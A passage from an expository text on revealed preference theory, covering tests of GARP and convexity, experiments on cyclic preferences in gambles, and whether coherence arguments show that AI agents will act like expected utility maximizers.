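Polisson and Renou trace this to the freedom to renumber a ranking. In their example, (3, 1) is halfway between (4, 1) and (2, 1), and it cost the same as (2, 2) when she bought (2, 2). If we gave (4, 1), (2, 2) and (2, 1) utilities of 3, 1 and 0, a concave function would have to give (3, 1) at least 1.5, and could not explain why she bought (2, 2) instead. But only the order matters, so we can use 3/4, 1/2 and 0, which makes the top step smaller than the bottom one. With finitely many bundles, we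 can always make the steps shrink fast enough as utility rises. We have less freedom if the numbers represent more than an order, as in expected utility theory, and Polisson and Renou note that concavity can then be a restriction.

The monomaniac with utility function u = x² + y² and $10 to spend buys (10, 0) at prices (1, 1.1) and (0, 10) at prices (1.1, 1). She ranks their midpoint, (5, 5), below both bundles, so her preferences are not convex. But the concave function x + y also explains both purchases, since each time she buys as many units as her money allows.

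Afriat's method gives another utility function that fits her purchases. If both bundles she bought have a utility of 10 and each extra dollar adds 1 to utility, the function is the lower of x + 1.1y and 1.1x + y, which gives (5, 5) a utility of 10.5. So one function ranks (5, 5) below (10, 0), one ranks them equally and one ranks (5, 5) above. We cannot tell from her purchases which ranking is right, because (5, 5) would have cost $10.50 each time and she never had the chance to turn it down.

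Further purchases at fixed prices would not help, because whatever she buys is also a best choice for someone with the utility function x + y, such as the earlier buyer of two interchangeable brands of sugar.

Purchases cannot refute convexity by revealing a strict preference for each extreme over (5, 5). To reveal this preference for (10, 0), she must buy it when it costs more than (5, 5). This requires x to cost more than y, so (0, 10) is also cheaper than (10, 0), and her purchase reveals a strict preference for (10, 0) over (0, 10). By the same reasoning, buying (0, 10) when it costs more than (5, 5) would reveal the opposite preference. Together, the two purchases would violate GARP, so no increasing utility function could explain them, whether or not it represented convex preferences.

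Dziewulski and colleagues report a result by Philip Reny (2015) that an increasing utility function with convex preferences can explain any record of purchases that satisfies GARP, even an infinite one. If the record is infinite, though, the function may have to be discontinuous, and a concave one may not exist.

Purchases can sometimes refute strict convexity, which a falling rate of substitution requires. Suppose each good costs $1, and a consumer with $10 a day buys (10, 0) one day and (0, 10) the next. She satisfies GARP, because neither bundle is cheaper than the other. But if her preferences were strictly convex, she would prefer (5, 5) to at least one of the bundles she bought, and she could have afforded it on both days.

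The relevant test is the strong axiom, which forbids loops of revealed preference among different bundles, even if no step is strict. If a finite record of purchases satisfies it, a strictly concave utility function can explain them. So purchases at fixed prices can refute the claim that the rate of substitution always falls, but not the claim that it never rises. Refuting the first claim without violating GARP requires a coincidence, because whenever the consumer buys a bundle in the loop, the next bundle must cost exactly the same at current prices.

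### Menus that can refute convexity

We can test convexity directly by offering the consumer a choice between (10, 0) and (5, 5), and then one between (0, 10) and (5, 5). If she strictly prefers the extreme bundle both times, her preferences are not convex, because (5, 5) is a mixture of the two extremes and is worse than both.

She might choose (10, 0) over (5, 5) even though she is indifferent between them. We can rule that out by offering her a choice between slightly less, for example (9.9, 0), and (5, 5). If she takes (9.9, 0), and more is better, she must strictly prefer (10, 0) to (5, 5). The consumer with u = x² + y² would take (9.9, 0), since its utility is about 98 and the utility of (5, 5) is 50.

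Forges and Minelli (2006), in *Afriat's Theorem for General Budget Sets*, treat such a choice as an unusually shaped budget. If the consumer can throw away what she doesn't want, she can have anything contained in either bundle. They prove that GARP is still the right test for an increasing utility function when budgets have curved or kinked edges, but the function need no longer be concave, so convexity must be tested separately.

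Their test applies to convex budgets whose edge is smooth at the bundle the consumer chooses. It extends each budget to the tangent line at that bundle, then checks GARP on these larger budgets. If her preferences are convex, the bundles she prefers to her choice form a convex set that doesn't overlap the original budget, so a straight line separates the two. Because the edge is smooth there, that line must be the tangent. She therefore cannot prefer any bundle in the larger budget to her choice.

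In an earlier example, n units of either good cost n³ dollars, and the consumer with u = x² + y² spent $54 on (3, 3). The line tangent to her budget curve at (3, 3) is x + y = 6. Suppose that n units of y now cost 4n³ dollars, the cost of x is unchanged, and she has $68. Her best choice is (4, 1), and the tangent line there is 4x + y = 17.

Her choices satisfy GARP, because she could not afford (4, 1) the first time or (3, 3) the second. But if her preferences were convex, she would strictly prefer (3, 3) to (4, 1), because (4, 1) lies below the first line (4 + 1 < 6). She would also strictly prefer (4, 1) to (3, 3), because (3, 3) lies below the second line (4 × 3 + 3 < 17). She can't strictly prefer each to the other, so her preferences are not convex.

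If each further unit costs less than the last, as with bulk discounts, convexity is as hard to refute as it is at fixed prices. The bundles the consumer cannot afford then form a convex set. Forges and Minelli show, as Rosa Matzkin had in 1991, that a concave utility function can explain any finite record of purchases that satisfies GARP on such budgets.

Cherchye, Demuynck and De Rock (2014), in *Revealed preference analysis for convex rationalizations on nonlinear budget sets*, find a condition that also covers budgets that are not convex or have a kink at the chosen bundle. For each choice, they look for a region that could contain everything the consumer considers no better than what she chose. The region must include the whole budget but no bundle with more of every good than the chosen one, and the bundles outside it must form a convex set. Convex preferences can explain the choices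 if and only if we can pick these regions so that GARP holds when they replace the budgets.

At fixed prices, the budget itself is such a region, so the condition reduces to GARP. A kinked budget may allow several regions, and the consumer passes if at least one combination of them satisfies the condition. When every budget consists of finitely many straight-edged pieces, linear programming can check this.

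Taxes create budgets of this kind. Cherchye and colleagues use the Belgian tax system, but here is a simpler example. Suppose a worker keeps €20 an hour for her first 20 hours each week and €10 an hour after that. She works 38 hours and takes home €580. After a reform, everyone gets €60 a week and keeps €14 for every hour they work, so she would now take home €592 for 38 hours.

GARP implies that she will not switch to anything between 10 and 35 hours. She would now get €340 for 20 hours, for example, but before the reform she could have got €400 for them and chose to work 38 hours instead. GARP allows her to switch to 5 hours, because she would now get €130 for them and could previously have got only €100.

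Convexity also rules out that switch. Around 38 hours, the edge of her old budget lies on a straight line of €200 plus €10 an hour. If her preferences are convex, her old choice was at least as good as anything on or below that line, including options she could not have afforded. At 5 hours the line is at €250, so working 5 hours for €130 must be worse than working 38 for €580. If she does switch, her preferences are not convex. She may want either a full career or plenty of free time, and see little point in anything in between.

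Cherchye and colleagues suggest testing for GARP first and then for convexity. If a person's choices pass only the first test, an increasing utility function explains them but convex preferences do not. So convexity is a testable hypothesis about people who face taxes like these, but not about shoppers who face fixed prices.

### Goods that come in whole units

Polisson and Quah (2012) point out in *Revealed Preference in a Discrete Consumption Space* that when goods are indivisible, even a violation of GARP may be compatible with an increasing utility function. In an example from Dziewulski and colleagues, someone buys one unit of x and no y at prices (3, 2), and one unit of y and no x at prices (2, 3). Buying the more expensive good each time violates GARP. But if she can buy only whole units and has $3 to spend, the utility function x + y explains both purchases, because she likes the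 two goods equally, can afford only one unit of either, and could not have bought anything with the dollar she would have saved.

Some violations cannot be explained this way. In one of Polisson and Quah's examples, a consumer buys (1, 2) at prices (3, 3), when (2, 0) would have cost less, so she must find (1, 2) at least as good as (2, 0). At prices (6, 2), she buys (2, 0) for $12, when (1, 3) would have cost the same, so she must find (2, 0) at least as good as (1, 3). But any increasing utility function ranks (1, 3) above (1, 2), so none can explain both purchases.

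The excuse also disappears if the consumer can spend the leftover dollar on something divisible, such as petrol. She then does better to buy the cheaper of two equally good items and spend the difference on petrol. Polisson and Quah prove that a consumer who makes the best use of her money in this way will satisfy GARP even if all the goods in the record are indivisible. So a violation of GARP is usually more telling in a shop than in a laboratory where subjects lose any tokens they don't spend.

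Choices from finite menus can also distinguish between weaker and stronger versions of the assumption that more is better. Cosaert and Demuynck (2013), in *Revealed preference theory for finite choice sets*, show that such choices may fit a utility function that rises when the amounts of all goods rise, but not one that rises whenever the amount of any good does. Someone who cares only about complete pairs of shoes might choose one left and one right shoe over the same pair with a spare left shoe. Her choice shows that more of one good is not always better for her, though more of both may still be. When people buy at fixed prices, however, Afriat's theorem implies that purchases that fit the first kind of function always fit the second kind too.

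### What a refutation has to assume

A violation of GARP shows that at least one of a set of assumptions is false, but not which one. One of them is that the consumer's tastes are stable. Suppose x is ice cream and y is soup. In July ice cream costs $2 and soup $1, and a woman buys four ice creams and one soup. In January the prices are reversed, and she buys one ice cream and four soups. These are the purchases of (4, 1) and (1, 4) that violated GARP, but she is just buying what suits the weather. Ice cream may even cost more in July, and soup in January, because other people also want them then.

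We could say that her tastes changed, or that ice cream in July and ice cream in January are different goods. Either description removes the violation. But as with the redescribed options earlier, we need a reason to think that the weather matters to her and the day of the week, for example, does not.

A description of the options must also include whatever affects how the buyer ranks them. Most records cover only some of the things a person buys. Polisson and Quah note that we can then infer her preferences among the recorded goods only if those preferences don't depend on what else she has. If someone wants more bread whenever she has cheese at home, and the record leaves out cheese, her purchases of bread and rice may look inconsistent when they aren't.

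We also have to assume that more is better, or at least that for any bundle there is a slightly different one that the buyer prefers. Without such an assumption, no purchases could refute anything, because someone who is indifferent between all bundles might buy any of them. Stronger assumptions about what she prefers can make more purchases count as violations. Suppose a ticket that pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads costs $2, and one that pays $1 if it lands tails costs $1. Someone buys one heads ticket, when for the same money she could have bought two tails tickets and had an equal chance of winning twice as much. If the tickets are divisible, her purchase satisfies GARP, as any single purchase would. But it is incompatible with preferring larger prizes at the same odds.

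A record may also satisfy GARP because the consumer had no opportunity to violate it. Suppose prices never change, and a consumer's income rises every year and she spends all of it. She can then afford each year's bundle in later years but not in earlier ones, so her purchases cannot form a cycle, even if she chooses at random.

A consumer can violate GARP even if her preferences are acyclic. Suppose she strictly prefers one bundle to another only when the first has more of some good and no less of any other, and is otherwise indifferent. Her strict preferences never form a cycle. But every bundle that uses up her budget is among her best options, so she might choose any of them, and her purchases can violate GARP. Her preferences are not transitive, because she is indifferent between (4, 1) and (1, 4), and between (4, 1) and (1, 5), but prefers (1, 5) to (1, 4).

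We can exclude this consumer if we assume, as the money-pump argument does, that a small bonus always breaks a tie. Suppose someone buys (4, 1) when (1, 4) costs less. If she were indifferent between them, she would prefer (1, 4) with a little extra, which she could afford, and she would have bought that instead. If her preferences are complete, she must strictly prefer (4, 1). With this premise, the purchases of A, B and C in the table do reveal a cycle of strict preferences.

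The purchases of (4, 1) and (1, 4) are not evidence of cyclic preferences, because they would imply that the consumer strictly prefers each bundle to the other. That is impossible by definition, so she must have changed her tastes, made a mistake or broken another of the assumptions. Dziewulski and colleagues note that with only two goods, every violation of GARP includes a pair of purchases that conflict in this way. We therefore need records of at least three goods to find evidence of cyclic preferences in what someone buys at fixed prices.

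## What experiments found about cycles and convexity

Experimenters who look for cycles usually ask people to choose between two options at a time, which avoids the limits of purchase records. But people who face the same pair twice often choose differently the second time. Most of the dispute about the evidence is over whether cycles in people's choices come from their preferences or from this inconsistency.

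### Tversky's gambles

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, designed five gambles to tempt people into a cycle. Each has a single prize.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Participants saw the chance of winning as the black part of a disc, without a number. Tversky expected some of them to ignore the small difference between neighbouring discs and choose the larger prize, preferring a to b, b to c, c to d, and d to e. The discs for a and e differ more, so he expected the same people to choose e over a for its better odds.

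He tried these five pairs on 18 Harvard students and kept the eight who mostly chose this way. Over five weekly sessions, each of the eight chose between every pair of gambles 20 times. One of them chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose e over a 85% of the time.

Tversky counted a person as preferring whichever option they chose more than half the time. Choices satisfy weak stochastic transitivity if these majority preferences are transitive. Six of the eight students violated it, and five of the violations were statistically significant by Tversky's test. One student explained that he chose the gamble with the higher prize when the two differed little and the one with the higher probability of winning when they differed a lot. When Tversky described transitivity to the students, they were almost certain that their own preferences satisfied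 it.

The number of people who choose in a cycle depends heavily on the options. Tversky showed another 36 students three sets of gambles. Thirteen chose in the expected pattern with the original set, but only six did when he doubled the differences in probability, and eight when he cut the differences in prize from 25 cents to about 10 cents. His results show that some people can be led into cyclic choices, but not how common such choices are in ordinary life.

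In 1985, Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne found a mistake in Tversky's statistical test. With a corrected test, only one student's violation was significant. Using more accurate methods that statisticians have developed since, Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues found significant violations for three students (*Violations of transitive preference*, 2024).

### Preferences that change between choices

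Even a significant violation of weak stochastic transitivity need not come from cyclic preferences. Regenwetter and colleagues imagine a professor who meets a student three times a week and always prefers the meeting place closest to where she has just taught. On Mondays she ranks the alumni centre first, the library second and the coffee shop third. On Wednesdays she ranks the library first, the coffee shop second and the alumni centre third, and on Fridays the coffee shop first, the alumni centre second and the library third. Over the term she chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two thirds of the time. Her majority preferences form a cycle, although her preferences on any given day do not.

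If someone's ranking changes but is always transitive, her choices still have to obey another rule. Suppose she prefers A to B 70% of the time and B to C 60% of the time. She must then have both preferences at once at least 30% of the time, and whenever she does, she also prefers A to C. In general,

P(A over C) ≥ P(A over B) + P(B over C) − 1.

Tversky's student chose a over c 70% of the time and c over e 60%, so by the triangle inequality he should have chosen a over e at least 30% of the time. He did so only 15% of the time, which is three choices out of 20 instead of at least six. Regenwetter and colleagues tested all the inequalities for each student together and found that his violations could easily be due to chance (p = 0.34). Of the eight students, one clearly violated the inequalities and another was borderline.

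They also ran a new experiment with 18 students at the University of Illinois, without selecting those prone to cycles. One set of gambles was Tversky's, with the prizes adjusted for inflation. In a second set, all the gambles had the same average winnings, and in a third, the prizes were vouchers for things like coffees and film rentals. Each student chose 20 times from every pair in each set, with other gambles in between to make earlier answers harder to remember. Only two of the 54 sets of results violated the inequalities significantly, both from the same student. At the 5% level, chance alone could produce two or three violations.

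The test could have missed real violations, but probably not many large ones. When Regenwetter and colleagues simulated 1,000 people whose choice probabilities violated the inequalities, the test detected 77% of them. They also reanalysed 107 sets of pooled results from earlier studies and found significant violations in four. In an experiment by the biologist Thomas Waite, however, four of 12 birds violated the inequalities significantly.

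Counting the cycles in each person's choices can mislead, because a single inconsistent choice can create one cycle or many. Suppose someone chooses between every pair of 102 options according to a single ranking, except that she chooses the worst over the best. This one exception forms a three-option cycle with each of the other 100 options. If her one exception had instead been to choose the lower of two options two places apart, it would have formed only one such cycle.

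### Errors that look like cycles

Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, agrees that the evidence for cyclic preferences is weak, but thinks the triangle inequality is a poor test. In his example, someone answers 100 rounds of questions about A, B and C. In 66 rounds she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and in the other 34 all three preferences are reversed. She therefore chooses A over B 66% of the time, B over C 66% and A over C 34%. The triangle inequality requires the last figure to be at least 32%, so she passes, although her preferences are cyclic in every round. To detect the cycles, we must look at which choices she makes together in the same round.

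The test also treats each choice as independent of the others. If the choices were independent, rounds close together would resemble each other no more than rounds far apart. In the Illinois data, Birnbaum found that for 15 of the 18 students, rounds were less alike the further apart they were. This suggests that the students' preferences drifted slowly during the experiment or that the students learned from their earlier choices.

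In Birnbaum's own model, a person has fixed preferences within each round but sometimes makes a mistake in reading, remembering or comparing the options. We can estimate how often this happens by asking the same question twice in a round. If someone errs with probability e each time, her two answers differ with probability 2e(1 − e). So if they differ 18% of the time, her error rate is 10%.

Suppose a person with this error rate really prefers A to B, B to C, and A to C. Her choices will form the cycle "A over B, B over C, C over A" if her only mistake is between A and C, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 8%. The opposite cycle takes two mistakes and has a probability of about 1%. We should therefore expect cycles in about 9% of her rounds even though her preferences are transitive, and only a higher rate would be evidence of cyclic preferences.

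Birnbaum and Roman Gutierrez used this method with 327 people and gambles much like Tversky's, but with prizes a hundred times larger. They estimated that about 1% had cyclic preferences among the three gambles they analysed. Birnbaum also found one Illinois student whose choices formed the same cycle of four gambles in 12 of 20 rounds. That looks like more than error, but such a pattern could have appeared in any of the five groups of four that can be drawn from five gambles, and Birnbaum leaves open whether it was real.

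Errors also complicate the tests of regret theory, which Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed in 1982. According to the theory, people choosing between two gambles consider how much they would regret not getting what the other gamble would have paid. Suppose one of three equally likely colours comes up.

| Gamble | Red | White | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 | $20 | $30 |
| B | $20 | $30 | $10 |
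| C | $30 | $10 | $20 |

Someone choosing between A and B misses out on $20 if she picks B and blue comes up, and on $10 if she picks A and either of the other colours comes up. If missing $20 bothers her more than twice as much as missing $10, she prefers A. By the same reasoning she prefers B to C, and C to A, so regret theory predicts a cycle in this direction.

Loomes, Chris Starmer and Sugden reported in 1989 and 1991 that people chose in the predicted cycles significantly more often than in the opposite ones. Random errors can also produce this imbalance. The person with a 10% error rate shows one cycle nine times as often as the other, so that cycle can be more common overall if more people have true rankings like hers than have the reverse.

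Barry Sopher and Gary Gigliotti repeated the experiments and explained the results by assuming that people have transitive preferences but make errors. But Regenwetter and colleagues point out that some of the error rates Sopher and Gigliotti had to assume were above 25%. Assuming that people are wrong that often about their own preferences is not very satisfying either. *Risky decision making* concludes that neither these experiments nor Tversky's are decisive, because transitive preferences could explain both. It adds that several attempts to reproduce Tversky's pattern failed.

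### Evidence from response times

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use response times to try to settle whether cycles come only from mistakes. People usually choose more slowly when they find the options nearly equal, which is also when they make the most mistakes. If cycles came only from mistakes, they should include slow choices. But in two earlier experiments, many cycles consisted entirely of choices that were fast for the person making them.

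Suppose someone usually chooses A over B. The formal method counts how often she chose each option within any given time limit. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that if she chose A at least as often as B within every limit, she really prefers A. Their proof assumes that stronger preferences lead to faster choices, but it assumes nothing about how errors are distributed.

They applied this to 60 people who had each made 960 choices between gambles, and to 30 people who had each made 200 choices in a brain scanner. The method identified a preference in 57% of the choices in the first experiment and 77% in the second. They then looked at each sequence of gambles that could form a cycle and for which they had identified every preference. On average, the preferences formed a cycle in 19% of a person's sequences in the first experiment and 14% in the second. The rate varied widely between people,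 and in the second experiment half of them had a rate of 9% or less.

These figures don't contradict Birnbaum's estimate of 1%, which is a share of people, not of possible cycles. But Alós-Ferrer and colleagues call their evidence conclusive, which seems too strong. Their theorem concerns a person's true choice probabilities and response times, while an experiment gives only a sample. One person whom they classify as having a real cycle chose a 38% chance of $425 over a 35% chance of $450 in 90% of trials. He also chose a 41% chance of $400 over the $425 gamble in 65% of trials, but chose the $450 gamble over the $400 one in 60%. That last figure is 12 choices out of 20, and 20 tosses of a fair coin would give at least 12 heads about a quarter of the time. The response times add information, but we would need more repetitions to be confident that his cycle is real.

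Ranyard and colleagues reanalysed Tversky's data and four replications to find which model of choice fits each person best. They compared two models that allow cycles. In one, people ignore differences below a threshold, as Tversky thought. In the other, people weigh the difference in prize against the difference in probability, but a large difference can count for more or less than the sum of the small differences within it. For two thirds of the participants about whom the models made predictions, a model that predicted violations of weak stochastic transitivity fitted best.

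Their review of earlier analyses of the four replications reports strong evidence against weak stochastic transitivity for over 20% of participants, and against the triangle inequality for about a quarter. "Strong" here means only that the results were more than about three times as likely under a model that allows violations as under one that doesn't. One of the four replications used participants selected for being prone to cycles, so the figures probably overstate how common cycles are in the general population.

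Together, these studies support the hypothesis that most people's preferences among simple gambles are transitive most of the time. They also give some reason to think that a minority have preferences that really are cyclic, but estimates of the size of this minority depend on disputed assumptions about errors.

### What a real cycle would show

Suppose Tversky's student really did prefer a to b, b to c, c to d, d to e, and e to a. The hypothesis that everyone's preferences are acyclic would then be false, but acyclic preferences could still be a good approximation. A few such people may make little difference to an economist's prediction of what a large group will do. If the cycles are predictable, though, a seller could design a range of products to exploit them.

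It is harder to say whether the student was irrational. He believed his preferences were transitive, so he might have changed some of them if Tversky had shown him the cycle. That would suggest he accepted transitivity as a norm and had failed to follow it. But his way of choosing saved effort and lost him little money. He gave up at most 12 cents in average winnings by taking the higher prize from neighbouring gambles, and he chose the better odds when the difference was 37 cents. A person who would lose more by thinking carefully than by choosing badly may be right to use such a rule, even if it sometimes leads to a cycle. The money-pump argument applies to someone who keeps these preferences when he knows exactly what a trader will offer him.

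A third possibility is that the student saw the options differently from how Tversky described them. Birnbaum suspects that some of Tversky's cycles were real but came from an illusion, in which two discs with nearly equal black parts look the same. The student would then have thought the two prizes had the same odds and, like anyone, taken the larger one. In that case, his choices came from a mistake about the discs rather than an unusual preference among gambles.

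This explanation also fits the evidence better than the rule of ignoring small differences. If people followed that rule, a probability shared by both gambles should not affect their choice. Birnbaum and Gutierrez offered people one gamble that paid $4.25 or $3.25 and another that paid $7.25 or $1.25. The researchers estimated that 95% of people preferred the first gamble when the chance of the higher prize was 5% in both, but only 7% did when it was 95% in both.

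As with Cathy, who expected to regret whatever she gave up, we could remove the cycle among A, B and C by describing each gamble together with the alternative given up for it. Whether we should depends on whether regret is worth caring about, which we can't learn from an experiment.

### How far purchases are from consistency

Experiments on budgets measure consistency by how serious a consumer's violations of GARP are. GARP is the axiom that forbids cycles of revealed preference with a strict step, and a single small violation makes a whole record of purchases inconsistent. Dziewulski and colleagues trace the usual approach to a 1973 paper by Afriat. Economists shrink all of a consumer's budgets by the same percentage, and count a bundle as one she turned down only if she could have afforded it with the smaller budget. The efficiency index is the largest fraction of each budget that they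 can keep without leaving any violations.

In an earlier example, a consumer spent $9 on (4, 1) when (1, 4) would have cost $6, and later spent $9 on (1, 4) when (4, 1) would have cost $6. We have to cut her budgets by a third, to $6, before the violation disappears, so her index is 0.67. If (4, 1) had cost $8.10 on the second occasion, a cut of just over a tenth would have been enough, because removing one of the two comparisons breaks the cycle, and her index would be 0.9. Someone with no violations has an index of 1.

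Syngjoo Choi, Shachar Kariv, Wieland Müller and Dan Silverman used this index in *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), an experiment with 1,182 Dutch adults. Each participant divided a budget between two accounts 25 times, at prices that changed each round. Only one account paid out, and each was equally likely to be chosen. The average index was 0.88, compared with about 0.66 for simulated participants who chose at random. People with higher scores also tended to be wealthier, even after the economists controlled for factors such as income and education.

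The comparison with random choice matters because some sets of budgets leave little room for violations, even by someone choosing at random. The index also reflects only the most serious violation, so someone with one serious violation can get the same score as someone with ten.

A high score doesn't guarantee sensible choices either. Like the earlier buyer of the overpriced heads ticket, a participant who always put everything into the first account would have no violations. With only two accounts, a low score points to mistakes or changes of mind, because purchases can reveal cycles of strict preference only with three or more goods. Even then, the prices have to be suitable. Cherchye and colleagues, in *Transitivity of preferences: When does it matter?*, identify the prices and incomes at which transitivity can add anything to the test.

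Nor can these experiments test convexity separately, because the prices in each round are fixed.

### Measuring indifference curves

Experimenters can test convexity by trying to trace a person's indifference curves directly. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone did this in *The Indifference Function* (1931). He asked one person to compare many combinations of hats and shoes, and of hats and overcoats, with a standard combination. He drew a curve between the combinations she accepted and those she rejected. He then used the results to predict her choices between shoes and overcoats, with some success.

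Thurstone assumed that equal percentage increases in a good add equal amounts of satisfaction, so that utility is a weighted sum of logarithms. Every function of this kind represents strictly convex preferences, so his curves had the usual convex shape whatever the subject said. The experiment tested how well such curves fitted her answers. If a small part of her true indifference curve had bowed outward, he would have treated it as error.

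W. Allen Wallis and Milton Friedman raised a different objection in 1942. Thurstone's subject never received any hats or shoes, and they doubted that people's answers to imaginary questions reveal what they would choose in practice. A person has little reason to think hard about whether she prefers eight hats and eight pairs of shoes to some other combination if she will receive neither. They also doubted that experimenters could do much better with real goods, because it is hard to keep the rest of a person's life the same while she makes her choices.

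For *The Experimental Determination of Indifference Curves* (1969), Kenneth MacCrimmon and Masanao Toda offered a small group of students combinations of money and ballpoint pens, and of money and French pastries. Some of the choices were real, and students had to eat the pastries on the spot. The indifference curves were mostly convex, but those for pastries could turn upward because, after a certain number, students wanted money to eat another one. This is the case Block and Aguirre Sotelo described, in which a good becomes a nuisance.

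Alexandre Pastor-Bernier, Charles Plott and Wolfram Schultz (2017) ran many more trials with rhesus monkeys, in *Monkeys choose as if maximizing utility compatible with basic principles of revealed preference theory*. A monkey chose between two bundles, each with some amount of two drinks. The experimenters kept one bundle fixed and varied the amount of one drink in the other until the monkey chose each bundle half the time. They counted those two bundles as equally good, and repeated the procedure until they had enough points to draw an indifference curve.

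Most of the indifference curves were straight or bowed towards the origin, as convexity requires, but a few bowed away from it. The monkeys' choices were still transitive, and they remained consistent when the experimenters added more options. If the unusual curves are accurate, some of the monkeys had transitive preferences that were not convex. That would refute the hypothesis that convexity holds for all pairs of goods, without showing that the monkeys had made a mistake.

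Tests of convexity have to account for errors as carefully as tests for cycles do. Suppose someone prefers (10, 0) to (5, 5), and (5, 5) to (0, 10). These preferences are compatible with convexity. But if her error rate is 10%, she will choose both extremes over the mixture 9% of the time, by answering the first question correctly and the second wrongly. An outward bend in an indifference curve is therefore good evidence against convexity only if it persists over many repetitions.

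How the goods are described matters too, as it did for ice cream in July and January. Ten pastries to eat now and ten to eat over two weeks are different options, and a student's preferences could be convex for one kind but not the other.

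## What coherence arguments establish about artificial agents

Experiments on people and monkeys don't establish how artificial agents will choose. Some AI safety researchers think we can partly predict this without experiments, using coherence arguments. These are arguments that an agent with inconsistent preferences would act to its own certain disadvantage, for example by wasting resources. The researchers conclude that capable AI systems will act as if they maximize expected utility. Even if these arguments succeed, they don't establish whether an AI system will care about many things or only one.

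### From wasted resources to utility functions

Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that self-improving AI systems will clarify their goals, represent them as utility functions and try to act like the rational agents of economic theory. He called such tendencies drives, meaning that they will appear in sufficiently advanced systems of any design unless something explicitly counteracts them.

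*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Yudkowsky 2017) defends the idea behind this with a money pump. Someone with cyclic preferences among pizza toppings makes three swaps, paying a cent for one of them, and ends up with the slice he started with. Yudkowsky calls this a dominated strategy, because keeping the first slice would certainly have been better. He also quotes Omohundro's example of someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose, and who will therefore waste a lot of time taking taxis between them.

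Yudkowsky extends the argument to goods that come in amounts. Alice has eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends up with five apples and one orange, having lost three apples for nothing. No fixed value of an orange in apples would explain her trades, because she gave four apples for each orange but got only two and three apples when she traded oranges back. Yudkowsky concludes that if we can't view an agent as giving consistent relative values to the things it wants, it could have had more of something without giving up anything else. He thinks similar reasoning about gambles leads to probabilities, and so to expected utility.

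He is more cautious about what this implies for real AI systems. Perfect consistency usually takes too much computation. But if a powerful system wastes nothing as far as we can tell, he thinks it may make sense to treat it as having consistent preferences. This claim is about how the system looks to less capable observers, and it doesn't require the system to contain a utility function.

### Whether inconsistent agents must lose

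*AI prediction case study 5* objects to Omohundro that even if a theorem shows that every agent other than an expected utility maximizer is exploitable, it does not follow that an AI system will be driven to become one. The system might remain exploitable. Tversky's student lost little by choosing in a cycle, and an AI system with a similar shortcut might lose less by keeping it than by using computation to remove it.

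Elliott Thornley goes further in *There are no coherence theorems*. He rejects, among other claims, the claim that any system either acts like an expected utility maximizer or throws away resources. The best-known theorem about expected utility, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that if an agent's preferences among gambles satisfy certain conditions, including completeness and transitivity, then some utility function represents them. The theorem is not about trades or losses, so it does not by itself support the claim Thornley rejects. Showing that an agent that breaks one of the conditions will lose something requires a further argument with its own premises, such as Gustafsson's.

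Completeness is the easiest condition to give up. The trader in the earlier example gives someone an orange for her apple, though she can't rank the two, then offers to swap them back if she pays a cent. She can protect herself by never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. She could have kept the apple without paying, so she refuses to pay a cent to get it back, and refusing doesn't go against any of her preferences.

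She can avoid a sure loss without acting as if she had a utility function. A preference for the orange could explain this exchange alone, but she might also keep an apple one day when offered an orange and a cent, and keep an orange another day when offered an apple and a cent. If more money is always better, no complete and transitive ranking fits both of those choices.

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, also rejects the argument from exploitation to expected utility. In a summary of his paper, Harris lists three claims that would together let us predict what AI systems will do, all of which Bales thinks are false:

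- AI will avoid exploitation.
- Avoiding exploitation means maximizing expected utility.
- We can predict the behaviour of agents that maximize expected utility.

The first claim is doubtful because an AI system may never meet a trader who could exploit it. The third is doubtful because we may know that an agent maximizes something without knowing what it maximizes.

An agent that ranks gambles by their worst outcome, and uses the average to break ties, prefers $1 for certain to an even chance of $100 or nothing. Suppose the agent instead receives its choice only if a coin lands heads, and otherwise gets nothing. The worst outcome is then nothing for both options, so the agent picks the gamble, which is worth $25 on average instead of 50 cents. Expected utility cannot explain both choices, because the coin halves the difference in expected utility between the two options without reversing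 it.

This agent can still avoid exploitation if it chooses a complete plan at the start and keeps to it. It never chooses a plan that would leave it a dollar worse off than another whatever happens, because the other plan has the better worst outcome. But to keep to its plan, it has to take the gamble once the coin has landed heads, even though it would then prefer the $1.

Gustafsson would object that both agents violate Decision-Tree Separability, because their choices depend on options that are no longer open. The objection is serious for a theory of how a rational agent should choose. It matters less for predicting AI systems, because an engineer could build a system that follows either rule, whether or not philosophers consider it rational.

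### Whether maximizing utility rules anything out

Rohin Shah objects that even if AI systems will maximize expected utility, it does not follow that they will be goal-directed. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarizes his reasoning as follows: any behaviour maximizes some utility function, but not all behaviour is directed at a goal. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, explains "goal-directed" as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely.

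The utility function that Shah needs is easy to construct. We assign 1 to the complete history that the system's behaviour brings about and 0 to every other. Omohundro's taxi passenger, who rides round San Francisco Bay for ever, maximizes a function like this. Her cycle disappears for the same reason Maurice's did when we redescribed his options.

One reply is to limit what the utility function can depend on. If the passenger cares only about which city she is in and how much money she has, then paying to travel in a circle is a waste. Coherence then rules out some behaviour, but only because we have assumed something about her goals. Knowing what she would do in situations she has not faced would also help, because fewer utility functions would fit her behaviour. But a function that assigns the highest utility to whatever she would do in each situation would still fit perfectly, so we would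 have to exclude such functions too.

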